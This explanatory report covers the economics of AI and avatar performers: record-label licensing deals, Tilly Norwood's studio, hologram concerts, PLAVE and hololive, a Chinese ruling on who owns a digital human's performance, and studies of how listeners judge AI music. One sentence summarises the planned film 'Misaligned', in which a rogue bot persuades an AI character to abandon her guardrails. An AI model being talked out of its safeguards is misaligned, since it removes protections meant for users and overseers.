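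Cheerful Music owes no lead singer a royalty for "RED", but it may have paid singers for the recordings used to train Lynn's voice. If it paid them a flat fee, a single payment replaced royalties that would have grown with every hit, as when a producer hires a session singer. The label still needs songwriters and staff to make the videos and run the accounts.

### From lawsuits to licences

Universal, Sony and Warner instead sued Suno and Udio, the two best-known song generators, in 2024 for training on their artists' recordings without permission. According to The Decoder, the three companies' subsidiaries made no offers for the synthetic artist Xania Monet because the act's songs were made with Suno, which the companies were suing.

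Since then, the majors have made a series of deals with AI companies.

| AI company | What it offers | Deals with the majors |
|---|---|---|
| Udio | A song generator | Universal (October 2025) and Warner (November 2025) settled their lawsuits and licensed their music |
| Suno | A song generator | Warner settled and licensed its music (November 2025) |
| Klay | A music model trained only on licensed songs | All three licensed their music (November 2025) |
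| Stability AI | Audio tools for professionals | Universal and Warner agreed to develop tools with it (autumn 2025); all three invested (August 2026) |

Udio's new service is meant to let users remix songs, cover them, or make new ones with an artist's voice. Artists and songwriters choose whether to take part, and receive credit and payment if they do, according to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay*. The service sells access to famous performers, so it depends on real artists who agree to take part.

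Udio also stopped its users from downloading the songs they made, which angered many of them. Under the new arrangement, which Udio calls a "closed system", users can play with the music inside Udio but cannot release it on Spotify, where it would compete with the labels' own recordings. Warner's deal with Suno is looser, since paying users can still download a limited number of songs.

Universal described the tools that Stability AI is developing as professional tools for artists, producers and songwriters, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Such tools could make a human singer's album cheaper to record. A label could also use them to make an artist of its own, although neither Universal nor Warner gave that as the purpose.

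On 25 August 2026, Stability AI announced that it had raised $76m from investors including all three major labels, according to *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It*, an opinion piece for independent musicians in Making Scene. The companies have not disclosed how much each invested, but it cannot have been much by the labels' standards, because the whole round was smaller than the £95m they spent on marketing in Britain alone in 2021.

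### Why a label might prefer to license

A label with a large catalogue has more to lose from synthetic artists than a newcomer does. Streaming services divide a shared pool of revenue among recordings, so a new act takes much of its income from existing acts, some of which are on the same label.

Suppose a label's recordings get 30% of all streams, and it pays its singers a 25% royalty. It launches a synthetic artist that earns $1m in streaming revenue that would otherwise have gone to other recordings. If the new act takes streams from all recordings in proportion to their share, the label's human singers bring in $300,000 less, of which the label would have kept $225,000. The label therefore gains $775,000, before the cost of making and promoting the act. A newcomer with no catalogue would gain the full $1m before those costs.

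The gain is smaller if the synthetic artist resembles singers the label already has. If those singers' recordings earn $800,000 less, the label loses the $600,000 it would have kept after royalties, and its net gain is $400,000. Even if the whole $1m was diverted from its own singers' recordings, the label would still be $250,000 better off, because it would no longer owe them royalties on that money.

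Competition with its own artists therefore makes launching a synthetic act less attractive to a label, but doesn't rule it out. If a rival launches the same act first, the label loses $225,000 in the first case and gains nothing. A label that expected its rivals to release many synthetic singers on streaming services would have good reason to release some too.

Licensing avoids this problem as long as the generated songs stay off the streaming services. In a closed system like Udio's, users can generate as many songs as they like without drawing on the streaming royalty pool. The label also gets paid for the use of recordings it already owns. If a licence brought in $1m and the label passed on 25% to its artists, it would keep $750,000, almost as much as it would gain from the synthetic artist in the first case. It wouldn't have to write songs or promote an unknown singer. It also wouldn't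 have to guess which persona the public would like, because the fee covers many recordings at once.

This only works if most AI companies accept such terms. Whatever Udio does, a song generator that lets users release their songs will still add to the competition. The download rights in Warner's deal with Suno show how hard it is to keep every song on the platform where it was made.

The majors also need their stars' cooperation. Udio's service is worth much more if famous singers agree to take part, and they might refuse if their label were using the same technology to launch competitors. Capitol had already signed FN Meka and apologized soon afterward. A start-up with no stars to offend faces much less risk.

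Labels also have a legal reason for caution. On 20 August 2026, an American judge refused to dismiss most of the claims that Suno had challenged in a lawsuit by the independent country singer Tony Justice. Justice alleges, among other things, that some of Suno's output is an unauthorised adaptation of copyrighted music. Suno disputes this, and the court has not yet ruled on it. But a label that built a star on Suno's output could face the same allegation that it might want to make to protect its own recordings.

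Labels may also keep more of the licensing money than the royalty rate suggests. Manatt, a law firm, says the deals leave several questions open, including whether AI income will count towards recouping a singer's advance. If a singer is £40,000 short of recouping and the label counts the singer's £5,000 share of AI income towards the advance, the shortfall drops to £35,000 and the label keeps the cash. A singer who had already recouped would receive the £5,000.

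According to Making a Scene, labels see an AI company as a threat if it uses their music without permission, a customer if it pays for the music, and possibly an investment if it offers them shares. Owning part of Stability AI gives the majors a small share of the profits if other people make successful synthetic artists with its tools, and a reason to learn what those tools can do. If listeners took to synthetic singers in large numbers, the majors would be well placed to launch their own, because they have the marketing staff and streaming-service contacts that a start-up lacks.

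### The business behind Tilly Norwood

Particle6, which owns Tilly Norwood, makes most of its money from other work. Van der Velden told an audience in Zurich in September 2026 that the company was "big in AI advertising, film, and TV", made co-productions and original commissions, and advised other studios on how to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*. Norwood advertises this work very effectively, because articles about a synthetic actor taking over Hollywood give Particle6 free publicity even if no film-maker wants to hire one.

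The company has changed its descriptions of the character accordingly. Van der Velden launched Xicoia, Particle6's talent division, in 2025 to "create, manage, and monetise digital stars" for films, podcasts, games and advertisements, according to IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation. On *Tilly Norwood*, the character's official website, Particle6 now calls her "an awareness project" and says she is not a replacement for anyone. The site also sells Tilly and anti-Tilly mugs for £22.50 each.

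Claims about demand for Norwood also need some caution, because they come largely from her owner. Smith (2025), in *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood*, repeated a report that several talent agents wanted to sign her. The A.V. Club's *Tilly Norwood creator says she's got 40 more just like "her"* later reported that the trade publication Deadline had taken van der Velden's word for this. A year on, Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026) reported van der Velden as saying that Norwood had received a huge number of offers, but that she had turned down every role in a traditional film.

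If that is right, the owner of Norwood, the best-known synthetic actor, has declined to put her in a role that a human might have played. Van der Velden plans to use the 40 or so further characters in a separate genre of AI films and shorts. These could still draw viewers and money away from ordinary films, but no human actor would lose a role to Norwood directly.

Xicoia also has a line of business that involves paying performers or their heirs. IBC reported that the company was working with several Hollywood stars who wanted to appear on screen as their present or younger selves, and with the estates of dead stars. They would appear as digital replicas. A replica of a star comes with an audience, which Xicoia would have to build from nothing for a new character, but the star or the estate can withhold consent and negotiate the price.

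Since the autumn of 2026, the public has also been able to talk to Norwood online, free for the first two minutes and for a small fee after that. A human star could not sell this on the same scale, since one actor cannot hold thousands of private conversations at once. Lunt (2026), in *AI "actor" Tilly Norwood says she is "not a threat"*, tried the service for a student newspaper and found the character formulaic, "like a more sophisticated Siri". It repeated itself and changed the subject when asked about British politics, but gave thorough answers about the environment and actors' jobs.

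A human performer helped create even this version. Jeremiah Krage, who has played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies* and a Cyberman in *Doctor Who*, worked with van der Velden on Norwood's personality, tone of voice and way of talking. *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer* (Creamer, 2026) reports that Particle6 then hired him as its head of character. Krage said that good AI characters "need more performance skill, not less".

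He has an interest in saying so, but the company's hiring supports him. In 2025 Xicoia was recruiting for nine jobs, including a junior comedy writer and a social media manager, according to Digital Watch's *Tilly Norwood creator accelerates AI-first entertainment push*. By July 2026 Particle6 had more than 30 staff. Van der Velden said in September that it had grown eight-fold, and in December that it had grown six-fold in just over a year. By either figure, the company has needed many more people to make its AI characters. If Krage left, though, Particle6 would lose a skilled employee but keep Norwood.

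### *Misaligned* and *Storm Dogs*

Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*, is still in development. Particle6 announced it on 6 July 2026, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. The comedy-drama is set in a digital world called the Tillyverse, where a rogue bot persuades Tilly to abandon her guardrails. She becomes more human and more famous, then ashamed that she was built from the work of all of humanity.

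10and5's *Tilly Norwood* reported that month that the film had no release date, director or announced human cast, and questioned whether it was a real project or a bid for attention. The film was still in development in the autumn. In December Particle6 appointed its first scripted producer, Laura Hafes, whose credits include *The Crown*, to lead work on its films. The appointment is a sign of serious intent, but it also means the project is at an early stage. No budget has been published, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a synthetic lead has made the film cheaper.

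Particle6 expects people to do much of the work. It spent months making test scenes to find out whether Norwood could carry a story, and during that time attracted interest from directors, costume designers and composers. Van der Velden concluded that AI could support high-quality drama "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time" (quoted in Considine, 2026, *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character*). The crew of *Misaligned* will combine AI specialists with film and television professionals, and Particle6 plans to train the film and television professionals in its methods.

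The company's other film relies on human actors even more. Rob Minkoff, who co-directed *The Lion King*, will be creative lead on *Storm Dogs*, about five dogs who bring a lost two-year-old home through a storm (Taylor, 2026, *Tilly Norwood Creators Team With 'Lion King' Director Rob Minkoff*). Particle6 plans to film the adult roles conventionally and begin production in 2027. It will create the dogs and the child, Poppy, with live performance, traditional film-making and AI. Actors will supply these characters' expressions, movements and timing, according to GeekTyrant's *STORM DOGS Film Project Teams THE LION KING Director Rob Minkoff*.

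Poppy is the more interesting case because a real child would normally play her. Young children can work only short hours, and no responsible producer would put a two-year-old in a flood. Using AI will therefore take a part from one human performer and create work for another behind the character's face, which makes Poppy closer to an avatar act than a synthetic artist. The production could avoid much trouble and some danger, but it would still have to pay an actor.

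### The Hollywood studios

The big studios were further behind. While SAG-AFTRA was presenting its new contract to members in May 2026, two studio sources said that using synthetic performers was still hypothetical for them, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

The sources were explaining why the studios would not accept a "Tilly tax", a payment to the union for every role given to a synthetic performer. They had a reason to play down the studios' plans, because the payment is easier to refuse if no studio is using synthetic performers. Still, a studio that had cast one in a major production would have struggled to hide it from the union, the crew and the press. The statement is probably accurate about leading roles, but it is less informative about synthetic extras in crowd scenes, who are far harder to notice.

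It is also weak evidence of the studios' intentions. They refused the tax but negotiated terms for using synthetic performers in future, so they probably have some interest in using them. According to TheWrap, studios and producers were already experimenting more with AI in general.

### Microdramas

Large-scale replacement seems more likely in microdramas than in Hollywood films. Microdramas are serials made for phones that tell a story in dozens of episodes, each a minute or two long. They are especially popular in China, where producers have begun to make some of them with AI.

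The short episodes suit AI video. Viewers watch on small screens, and many come for the cliffhangers without knowing who the actors are, so producers lose little by leaving human actors out.

Generating a whole series with AI can also save much more than the actors' pay, because the producer doesn't need cameras, costumes, lighting, a location or meals.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a microdrama costs $100,000 to film, including $20,000 for the cast, and that the producer spends another $400,000 on advertising. Producers in this business normally spend heavily on advertising because they have to attract viewers to each new series quickly. Replacing only the actors would save at most $20,000, or 4% of the total. If the producer could generate the whole series for $30,000, they would save $70,000, or 14%.

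The larger effect would be on the number of series. For the price of filming one story, the producer could generate three, advertise each a little, and spend the rest of the advertising budget on the one viewers liked. But if every producer released three times as many series, the price of advertising would probably rise and use up some of the saving.

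## What do avatar acts and hologram concerts show about owning a performer?

Several companies separated the persona from the performer before generative AI, and a few have made a lot of money from it. More than a million people a year buy tickets to watch digital copies of ABBA. PLAVE, a South Korean boy band whose members never show their faces, regularly sells a million copies of a record in its first week. But ABBA were already famous and helped make their copies, and PLAVE's animated characters sing and joke in the voices of five hidden performers. The owners of two other popular avatar acts angered fans when they changed or removed the person behind a character.

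### How a hologram concert works

The figures in a hologram concert are nearly always flat images that look solid from the seats. The oldest technique is Pepper's ghost, which the lecturer John Henry Pepper showed to London audiences in 1862. Pepper placed a large sheet of glass at an angle to the stage and hid a brightly lit actor. The audience saw the actor's reflection, which seemed to stand among the real furniture. Modern crews use a thin transparent foil instead of the glass and a video instead of the actor. A crew used this method at the Coachella festival in 2012 to show the rapper Tupac Shakur, who died in 1996, performing on stage.

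Other shows project the image onto a transparent screen from behind, or use a very large LED screen. LED gives a brighter picture, but the crew has to disguise the screen, usually by keeping the hall dark and matching the stage lights to the light in the image. When the organisers of a 2024 North American tour by the animated singer Hatsune Miku switched from a transparent screen to an ordinary LED one, many fans complained and some asked for refunds.

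The movements usually come from a person through motion capture, in which cameras track that person's body and face. This can happen months before the show or live during it. Many shows also put a real band on stage, so the audience has something live to watch while the vocals come from a recording.

The promoter of an ordinary tour pays for travel, hotels and crew in every city, and the singer normally takes most of the profit. The promoter of a hologram show pays for the images and equipment before selling any tickets, but can then repeat the performance as often as people will come. The band, the technicians and the hall still cost money every night.

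### ABBA Voyage

ABBA Voyage, which opened in London in May 2022, is the biggest test of this kind of business. The four members of ABBA spent about five weeks performing their songs in motion-capture suits. The effects company Industrial Light & Magic used the recordings, along with the movements of younger body doubles, to build digital copies of the group as it looked in the 1970s. The copies appear on a giant LED screen, accompanied by a live band, in a 3,000-capacity arena built for the show. MusicRadar's *Money Money Money* puts the total budget at £175m.

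Aniara, the company that runs the show, publishes yearly accounts. The figures below come from reports on those accounts in City AM (*Abba Voyage doubles profit as sales pass £100m*), Music Business Worldwide (*Abba Voyage generated $113m in 2024*) and Access All Areas.

| | 2022 (from May) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 675,600 | 1,097,597 | 1.06m |
| Ticket and show sales | £58.8m | £101.5m | £99.7m |
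| Film and stage rights | £38.1m | £2.0m | £4.7m |
| Pre-tax profit | £3m | £6.1m | £4.2m |

Demand for ABBA Voyage has held up well. Aniara staged 374 performances in 2024 and filled more than 90% of the seats, according to TicketNews' *ABBA Voyage sells over 1 million tickets in 2024* (2025). The producers have since extended the run as its fifth anniversary approaches, WhatsOnStage reports in *ABBA Voyage extends run as it prepares to celebrate fifth anniversary*.

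The profits are much less impressive than the attendance. Ticket sales in 2024 came to about £266,000 per performance (£99.65m ÷ 374). Aniara's cost of sales was £102.1m, or about £273,000 per performance, so a show without a travelling star can still be expensive to run. That average may include rent and fees for the use of the images, so it isn't the cost of adding one more show. Aniara's pre-tax profits for the three years total only about £13m, a small fraction of the £175m budget. The investors may have recovered more of their money through fees from Aniara.

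Suppose, for a rough estimate, that each performance costs £150,000 to put on, which is an invented figure. That would leave about £116,000 towards the £175m budget, so the investors would need around 1,500 performances, or four years at the present rate, to earn it back. If each performance cost £200,000, it would take seven years. In either case, the show would have to sell out almost every night for longer than most pop stars stay popular.

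Few acts could do this, and ABBA's producers seem to agree. According to the fan blog ABBA Registro (2025), they told the trade magazine Music Week that the show "was never a format to copy" and gave much of the credit to ABBA's appeal and songs. A company that owned an unknown synthetic singer would face similar costs for a show on this scale, but would not have fifty years of hits to sell the tickets.

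ABBA also have far more control than a performer whom a company wants to replace. All four members helped create the show, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ABBA Voyage has had a $2.7bn economic impact in the UK*, and the production belongs to Goldonder, which Björn Ulvaeus and Benny Andersson founded with the financier Conni Jonsson. Ulvaeus and Andersson also wrote most of the songs, so they earn songwriting income when the digital copies perform them. The group doesn't have to tour, but the show's owners still need its consent.

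### Whitney Houston's hologram

When a star is dead, the heirs have to give consent. Whitney Houston died in 2012, and four years later her estate blocked the broadcast of a hologram duet with Christina Aguilera because it thought the image wasn't good enough. The estate then worked with a different company, Base Hologram, on a full concert, which opened in Britain in February 2020. A body double supplied the movements, and a live band, singers and dancers shared the stage with Houston's image.

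Many British critics disliked the Houston hologram show. Some found the hologram unconvincing, and others thought it wrong to sell tickets to a performance that Houston had never agreed to give. The pandemic stopped live shows within weeks, so the tour never had a fair chance to find an audience. The show moved to a Las Vegas casino in October 2021, but it has been far less successful than ABBA Voyage.

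The two shows differ in too many ways to blame Houston's absence alone. ABBA Voyage had a far larger budget, its own arena and better timing. But ABBA could also approve their copies and speak up for them in interviews, which made it much harder for critics to call the show exploitative. Base Hologram had already postponed a planned Amy Winehouse tour in 2019, citing "unique challenges and sensitivities". A synthetic artist would avoid the objection that a show ignores a dead performer's wishes.

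### Hatsune Miku

Hatsune Miku is the best example of a singer who is popular without any human performing as her. Crypton Future Media, a Japanese music software company, released her in August 2007 as a product for home musicians. The voice actor Saki Fujita recorded short fragments of Japanese speech, and Yamaha software joined them to sing whatever melody and words a user entered. Crypton put a drawing of a teenage girl with long turquoise pigtails on the box.

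Users wrote songs for Miku and posted them on the video site Nico Nico Douga, where other users drew pictures, animated the videos and recorded their own versions. Crypton encouraged this by letting fans use the character for free in non-commercial work. Miku now performs around the world as a projected figure with a live band, and she opened for Lady Gaga on tour in 2014.

Miku comes closest to the performer the labels might want, because Crypton doesn't have to persuade Fujita to record each new song. But Crypton owns much less of the act than a label would own of Lynn, Cheerful Music's AI singer. Crypton owns the character and the voice software, while the songs generally belong to the thousands of people who wrote them. To use a hit in a concert, Crypton needs the songwriter's permission and may have to pay.

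This openness probably explains much of Miku's success. Fans had a reason to promote her because the songs were partly their own, and Crypton didn't have to guess which ones would be hits. A label that kept strict control of its synthetic singer would give up that free labour, but if it let fans write and own the songs, it would lose much of the income it had hoped to keep.

### PLAVE

Most avatar acts have a human performer in every song and conversation. PLAVE's five members appear as animated characters, but five anonymous men in motion-capture suits sing, dance and talk to fans live. The men also write and produce their songs and work on the choreography, according to *Virtual K-pop group Plave continues steady rise* (Kim, 2026).

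PLAVE's first single album sold about 28,000 copies in its first week in March 2023. *Hyperdrive*, in October 2026, sold about 1.32 million and reached number 31 on the main American albums chart, according to The Korea Times' *Virtual idol group PLAVE hits No. 31 on Billboard 200* (2026). Korean fans often buy several copies of an album to collect the cards inside, so there are fewer buyers than albums sold. But the group also filled two of Seoul's largest concert venues in 2025, which would be harder if it had only a few devoted collectors.

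PLAVE has been very profitable for Vlast, the technology company that owns the characters. Shin Dong-won of DSC Investment, which put money into Vlast, gave the company's results at an industry forum in June 2026. 신 (2026), in *플레이브, 서브컬처 넘어 대중화*, a Korean-language news report, lists them:

| | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ₩0.75bn | ₩1.19bn net loss |
| 2023 | ₩12.2bn | ₩1.8bn operating profit |
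| 2024 | ₩45.4bn | ₩9.9bn operating profit |
| 2025 (expected) | ₩85.5bn | ₩20bn operating profit |

An operating profit of ₩20bn would be 23% of the roughly $60m in revenue expected for 2025. The major labels' British businesses made 10–20% in most recent years. The margin shows that a company can do well from an act whose faces it owns, though it doesn't indicate how much Vlast pays the five performers, and Shin has an interest in presenting the investment as a success.

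Larger companies have had less success with acts that relied more on software. HYBE, the company behind BTS, launched the girl group SYNDI8 with synthesised voices in June 2024, but it won few fans. SM Entertainment's virtual singer Naevis had a promising first single later that year but has done little since. *As virtual idol groups multiply, can any match PLAVE's success?* (Pyo, 2026) quotes a publicist from a big Korean label who thinks PLAVE did better because fans became attached to "the personalities behind them".

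That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. SYNDI8 also suffered from an early plagiarism controversy, and Naevis hasn't released enough music to build a following. Several newer avatar groups have had human performers and haven't come close to PLAVE's success either. PLAVE's five performers may be unusually good at their jobs. That would also be a problem for Vlast, because designing five new characters would be much easier than finding five people who write hits and entertain an audience for hours.

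### The hololive streamers

The Japanese company COVER has built a much larger business on the same principle. Its agency, hololive, manages dozens of VTubers, online entertainers with animated bodies. Many talk, sing or play video games for viewers three to seven times a week. COVER's revenue grew from ¥5.7bn in the year to March 2021 to ¥43.4bn four years later, according to Stock Analysis' *COVER Corporation (TYO:5253)* (2025). In the year to March 2026 it was ¥49.3bn, or roughly $330m, with an operating profit of about ¥7.0bn, the company told investors in Logmi Finance's *Full-Year Results for FY2026/3 and Future Management Policies*.

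Most of this money comes from the characters' popularity outside the streams. Merchandise brought in ¥23.7bn, nearly half of the total, while streaming and related content brought in ¥9.1bn, according to figures from Envalith. COVER can put a character on a T-shirt or trading card without more work from the performer. From April to September 2026, its operating profit rose 35% although its revenue fell 3.6%. Licensing income, led by a new smartphone game, made up for declines elsewhere in the business, according to Quartr's *COVER Q2 2027 earnings summary*.

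This is the best financial evidence for owning a persona. COVER owns its avatars' faces from the start, so it doesn't have to negotiate to use them, as a record label does with a singer's face.

COVER's managers nevertheless treat the performers as the source of the value. They blamed weaker streaming and online merchandise sales partly on "changes in talent composition", after a run of departures. In the year to March 2027 they plan about ¥3.2bn of extra spending, equal to nearly half the operating profit they expect to make. Much of it is for better studios and for more managers and content directors to support the performers. The chief financial officer, Yosuke Kaneko, said it would be hard for the business to grow much in the longer term unless its core performers stayed active.

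Owning the character hasn't ended hold-up either. Hoshimachi Suisei, one of hololive's most successful singers, was an independent VTuber before joining the agency. In March 2026 COVER announced that her solo music and streaming would move to her own office, in which COVER would invest, while she stayed in hololive for group work, according to Japan IR (2026). Kaneko expected this to cost COVER several hundred million yen, less than 2% of its annual revenue, partly because other performers could use the concert dates. COVER kept some rights and income, but Suisei was still able to change the terms of their arrangement.

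### Replacing the person inside

A company that owns a character can legally hire someone else to play it, as cartoon studios regularly do. Several actors have voiced Mickey Mouse since the 1920s, and most viewers could not name any of them. Eline van der Velden, who calls Tilly Norwood "my Mickey Mouse", may hope for the same freedom. But writers decide what Mickey says, while a VTuber improvises for hours and often tells stories from the performer's own life, which another actor could not do from memory even if they copied the voice.

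Kizuna AI, who appeared in 2016, was the first character to call herself a virtual YouTuber and for a time the most popular. She claimed to be an artificial intelligence, but a voice actor, Nozomi Kasuga, played her. In the spring of 2019, Activ8, the company behind her, began to release videos in which, in the story, she had split into several versions of herself with different voices.

Many fans suspected that Activ8 was preparing to replace the original performer, and they protested. The company denied this, but in 2020 it moved Kizuna AI to a separate business, publicly named Kasuga as the voice, and made her an adviser. Two of the added versions became separate characters with new names. Kizuna AI already faced much more competition by 2019, so the new voices can't explain all of her decline. But her owners eventually restored the arrangement the fans wanted.

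A similar dispute arose over A-SOUL, a Chinese virtual girl group from the talent agency Yuehua and the technology company ByteDance. In May 2022 the group's managers announced that one of the five characters, Carol, would go into "hibernation" because of her performer's health and studies. Fans searched for the performer's private posts and concluded that she had been overworked, badly paid and mistreated. The companies denied mistreating her. Many fans stopped following the group, and its owners did not replace Carol's performer.

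Nobody tried a replacement in that case, so we don't know whether fans would have accepted one. Fans were angry about working conditions as well as losing Carol. But the dispute undermines one supposed advantage of a hidden performer, because fans found out about her and took her side even though the company had kept her identity out of the act.

COVER doesn't seem to think that replacing a character's performer would work. When the performer behind Gawr Gura, the hololive character with the most YouTube subscribers, left in May 2025 over disagreements with management, COVER ended the character's streams rather than hire another performer, even though the character had more than four million subscribers. Departing VTubers often start again with a new character, and fans who recognise the voice follow them, so the agency keeps the old character and its merchandise but loses much of the audience's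 affection.

### Who owned Ada's performance?

Fans can therefore be loyal to someone who is not the legal owner. In April 2023 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided who held the rights in a performance by Ada, a realistic digital woman created by the Shanghai company Xmov. Xmov had sued another company that altered two videos of Ada and posted them on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to advertise its own courses on virtual humans.

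The court first ruled that Ada could not hold any rights herself, because she was a tool that people had made and operated, and so was neither an author nor a performer. The performer was an Xmov employee whose voice, expressions and movements the company had captured and applied to Ada. Chinese law gives performers a related right, which is close to copyright, and the court found that this employee qualified for it.

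Xmov could still sue because the employee had performed as part of the job. For this kind of work, China's copyright law lets the employer and performer agree on who owns the economic rights, and gives them to the employer if there is no clear agreement. Xmov had a written agreement giving it those rights. It also held rights in Ada's appearance, as a work of art, and in the videos. The court ordered the other company to pay 120,000 yuan, about $17,000, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

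The ruling helps companies like Vlast or COVER, at least in China, because a proper employment contract can give them the economic rights in a hidden human's performance. But the performer keeps the right to be identified and to object to distortions of the performance, and can still quit or do the job badly. The ruling offers less to the owner of a fully synthetic artist. Without a human in the motion-capture suit, Xmov would have had no employee's performance to claim and would have needed to rely on its rights in the design and videos.

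In 2025, a South Korean court ordered a social media user to pay damages for insulting PLAVE's avatars because it found that the insults also harmed the people behind them.

### An act with nobody inside

These businesses are strong evidence that audiences don't need to see a human face. People have paid concert prices to see a cartoon, a projection and digital versions of ABBA's members as they looked in the 1970s. They have also bought enough merchandise to make an owned character worth more than its performances. A label that could create a synthetic artist as popular as a hololive star would have a very good business.

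That level of popularity is hard to reach. ABBA already had an audience, Miku's fans supplied the songs, and PLAVE and the hololive streamers spent years winning people over in live conversation. A new synthetic artist starts with none of these. Its owner can hire songwriters and pay for advertising, but that doesn't give fans a person to get to know.

AI could solve the problem that damaged Kizuna AI and A-SOUL, because a company can keep using the same artificial voice after its staff leave. It might also keep a character talking to fans all day. A good enough AI could eventually satisfy PLAVE's fans if they mainly want quick, funny replies from a character they like. But if they care that a real person is there, better software won't help, and may even make them more suspicious. PLAVE and hololive offer both the conversation and the person, so it's impossible to tell from their sales which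 matters more to fans.

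## Will audiences accept AI performers?

Many listeners enjoy AI-generated music when they don't know a computer made it, but they tend to rate the same music lower once they know. About four in ten streaming users say they would skip AI-generated music. AI tracks now make up more than half of the new music arriving at the streaming service Deezer on busy days, but only 1–3% of what people play there. A few synthetic singers have had hits, though some of the charts they topped require very few sales to reach number one. There is much less evidence about synthetic actors.

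"Acceptance" can mean that people can't tell an AI performer from a human, that they like its work when they don't know it's AI, that they still like it once they know, or that they pay for it and come back. A company that wanted to replace a star would need the last of these, but most of the research measures something easier to achieve.

### Can listeners tell the difference?

The best-known figure comes from Deezer (2025), which announced that 97% of people could not tell AI-generated songs from a human one. The research company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in October 2025, using quotas to match the populations of eight countries: the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Each person heard two fully AI-generated tracks and one human recording, and had to decide whether each was AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds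 many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human recording came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

Deezer's announcement doesn't define failure, but it probably means getting at least one of the three tracks wrong. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of respondents did. That could happen if people assume that most music is human. If they called each track human 80% of the time, whatever they heard, about 3% would get all three right (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%). The test is good evidence that AI rock doesn't arouse much suspicion, which is what the owner of a synthetic singer would care about, but weaker evidence that people can't hear any difference.

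*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2026) also found that listeners did worse than chance at identifying AI music. In September 2024, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri played four one-minute instrumentals to 152 people online. Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation, composed one calm and one upbeat piece, and Suno generated one of each from the same written instructions. About 50 of the listeners heard the tracks without labels and tried to identify the AI ones.

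With the upbeat music, 57% of listeners answered correctly. With the calm music, only 14% did, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. They evidently heard a difference between the two calm tracks but drew the wrong conclusion from it. People with more musical experience did no better. Song generators have improved a good deal since 2024, so the task is probably harder now.

### Does it matter who listeners think made the music?

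The same experiment tested whether labeling music as AI or human changes what people like. The researchers labeled each track correctly for a second group and incorrectly for a third, so the third group thought a human had composed the AI music.

| What listeners were told | Preferred the AI track (calm) | Preferred the AI track (upbeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 39% |
| The truth | 41% | 37% |
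| The wrong labels | 72% | 50% |

The calm AI track was popular only among listeners who didn't know AI had made it. Knowing made almost no difference to how many people liked the upbeat AI track, which was less popular to begin with. The groups were small and judged only four pieces of music. The difference between results with true labels and with wrong labels was barely statistically significant, and the difference between true labels and no labels was not significant.

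Most people who preferred AI music without a label thought a human had composed it, including 32 of the 34 who preferred the calm AI track and 12 of the 19 who preferred the upbeat one. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri suggest that these listeners may have liked the music because they believed it was composed by a human. They could also have concluded that a human composed it because they liked it. The comparison between groups in the table avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

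Listeners also chose which track better produced the intended mood. Overall, 59% picked the human track and 34% the AI one, although slightly more people preferred the AI tracks. Ray Chaudhuri works for Myndstream, which composed the human music, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the result to repeat the study.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reports a larger test of how labelling music as AI-made affects listeners. Each of the 178 participants rated 18 tracks from a set of 76 instrumentals, all made by AI. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music, and another that it came from film soundtracks, which implied a human composer. They told a third group that some tracks were human and some were AI, and asked them to guess which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, average liking was 3.18 for the "soundtracks", 2.88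 for the music labelled as AI, and 2.87 in the group that had to guess.

People who only suspected AI gave ratings as low as people who had been told about it. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company would gain little by being vague about whether its singer is real. Human singers might suffer too if listeners began to suspect AI in all music.

The label may matter less than these averages suggest. When Stammer and colleagues allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI, the gap between "soundtracks" and AI music shrank from 0.30 points to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible range ran from just below zero to 0.43 points, so the label could carry a moderate penalty or none. The choice of software mattered more. Listeners rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than those from another generator, Stable Audio, so a company could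 perhaps make up for the label by using better software.

The group that had to guess also rated how human each track sounded, and they usually preferred the tracks they found more human. The correlation was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. Again, it isn't clear whether sounding human made people like a track or liking a track made it sound more human to them.

Neither experiment included a singer. Listeners may not care much who composed a piano piece meant to help them relax, but they may feel cheated if they learn that nobody lived through the heartbreak in a love song. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Ansani and others, which Stammer and colleagues describe, where listeners rated identical piano performances more highly when they believed the pianist was human.

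### What listeners say they want

Ipsos repeated Deezer's survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people in the same eight countries. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 60% wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that 43% of streaming users would skip fully AI-generated songs and 41% would like to filter them out. But 61% would listen at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier.

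Greater exposure to AI music hasn't made people more enthusiastic about it. In Germany, half of respondents thought they had heard fully AI-generated music, up from 36% in 2025, yet the share who expected it to become popular fell from 46% to 33%. In the United States, the share who saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%. In Brazil, that share was 61%.

Deezer has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software for detecting AI music and promotes itself as the service that labels it. People may also overstate how much they would avoid AI, since saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to doing it. In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, people who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred the AI track two-thirds of the time.

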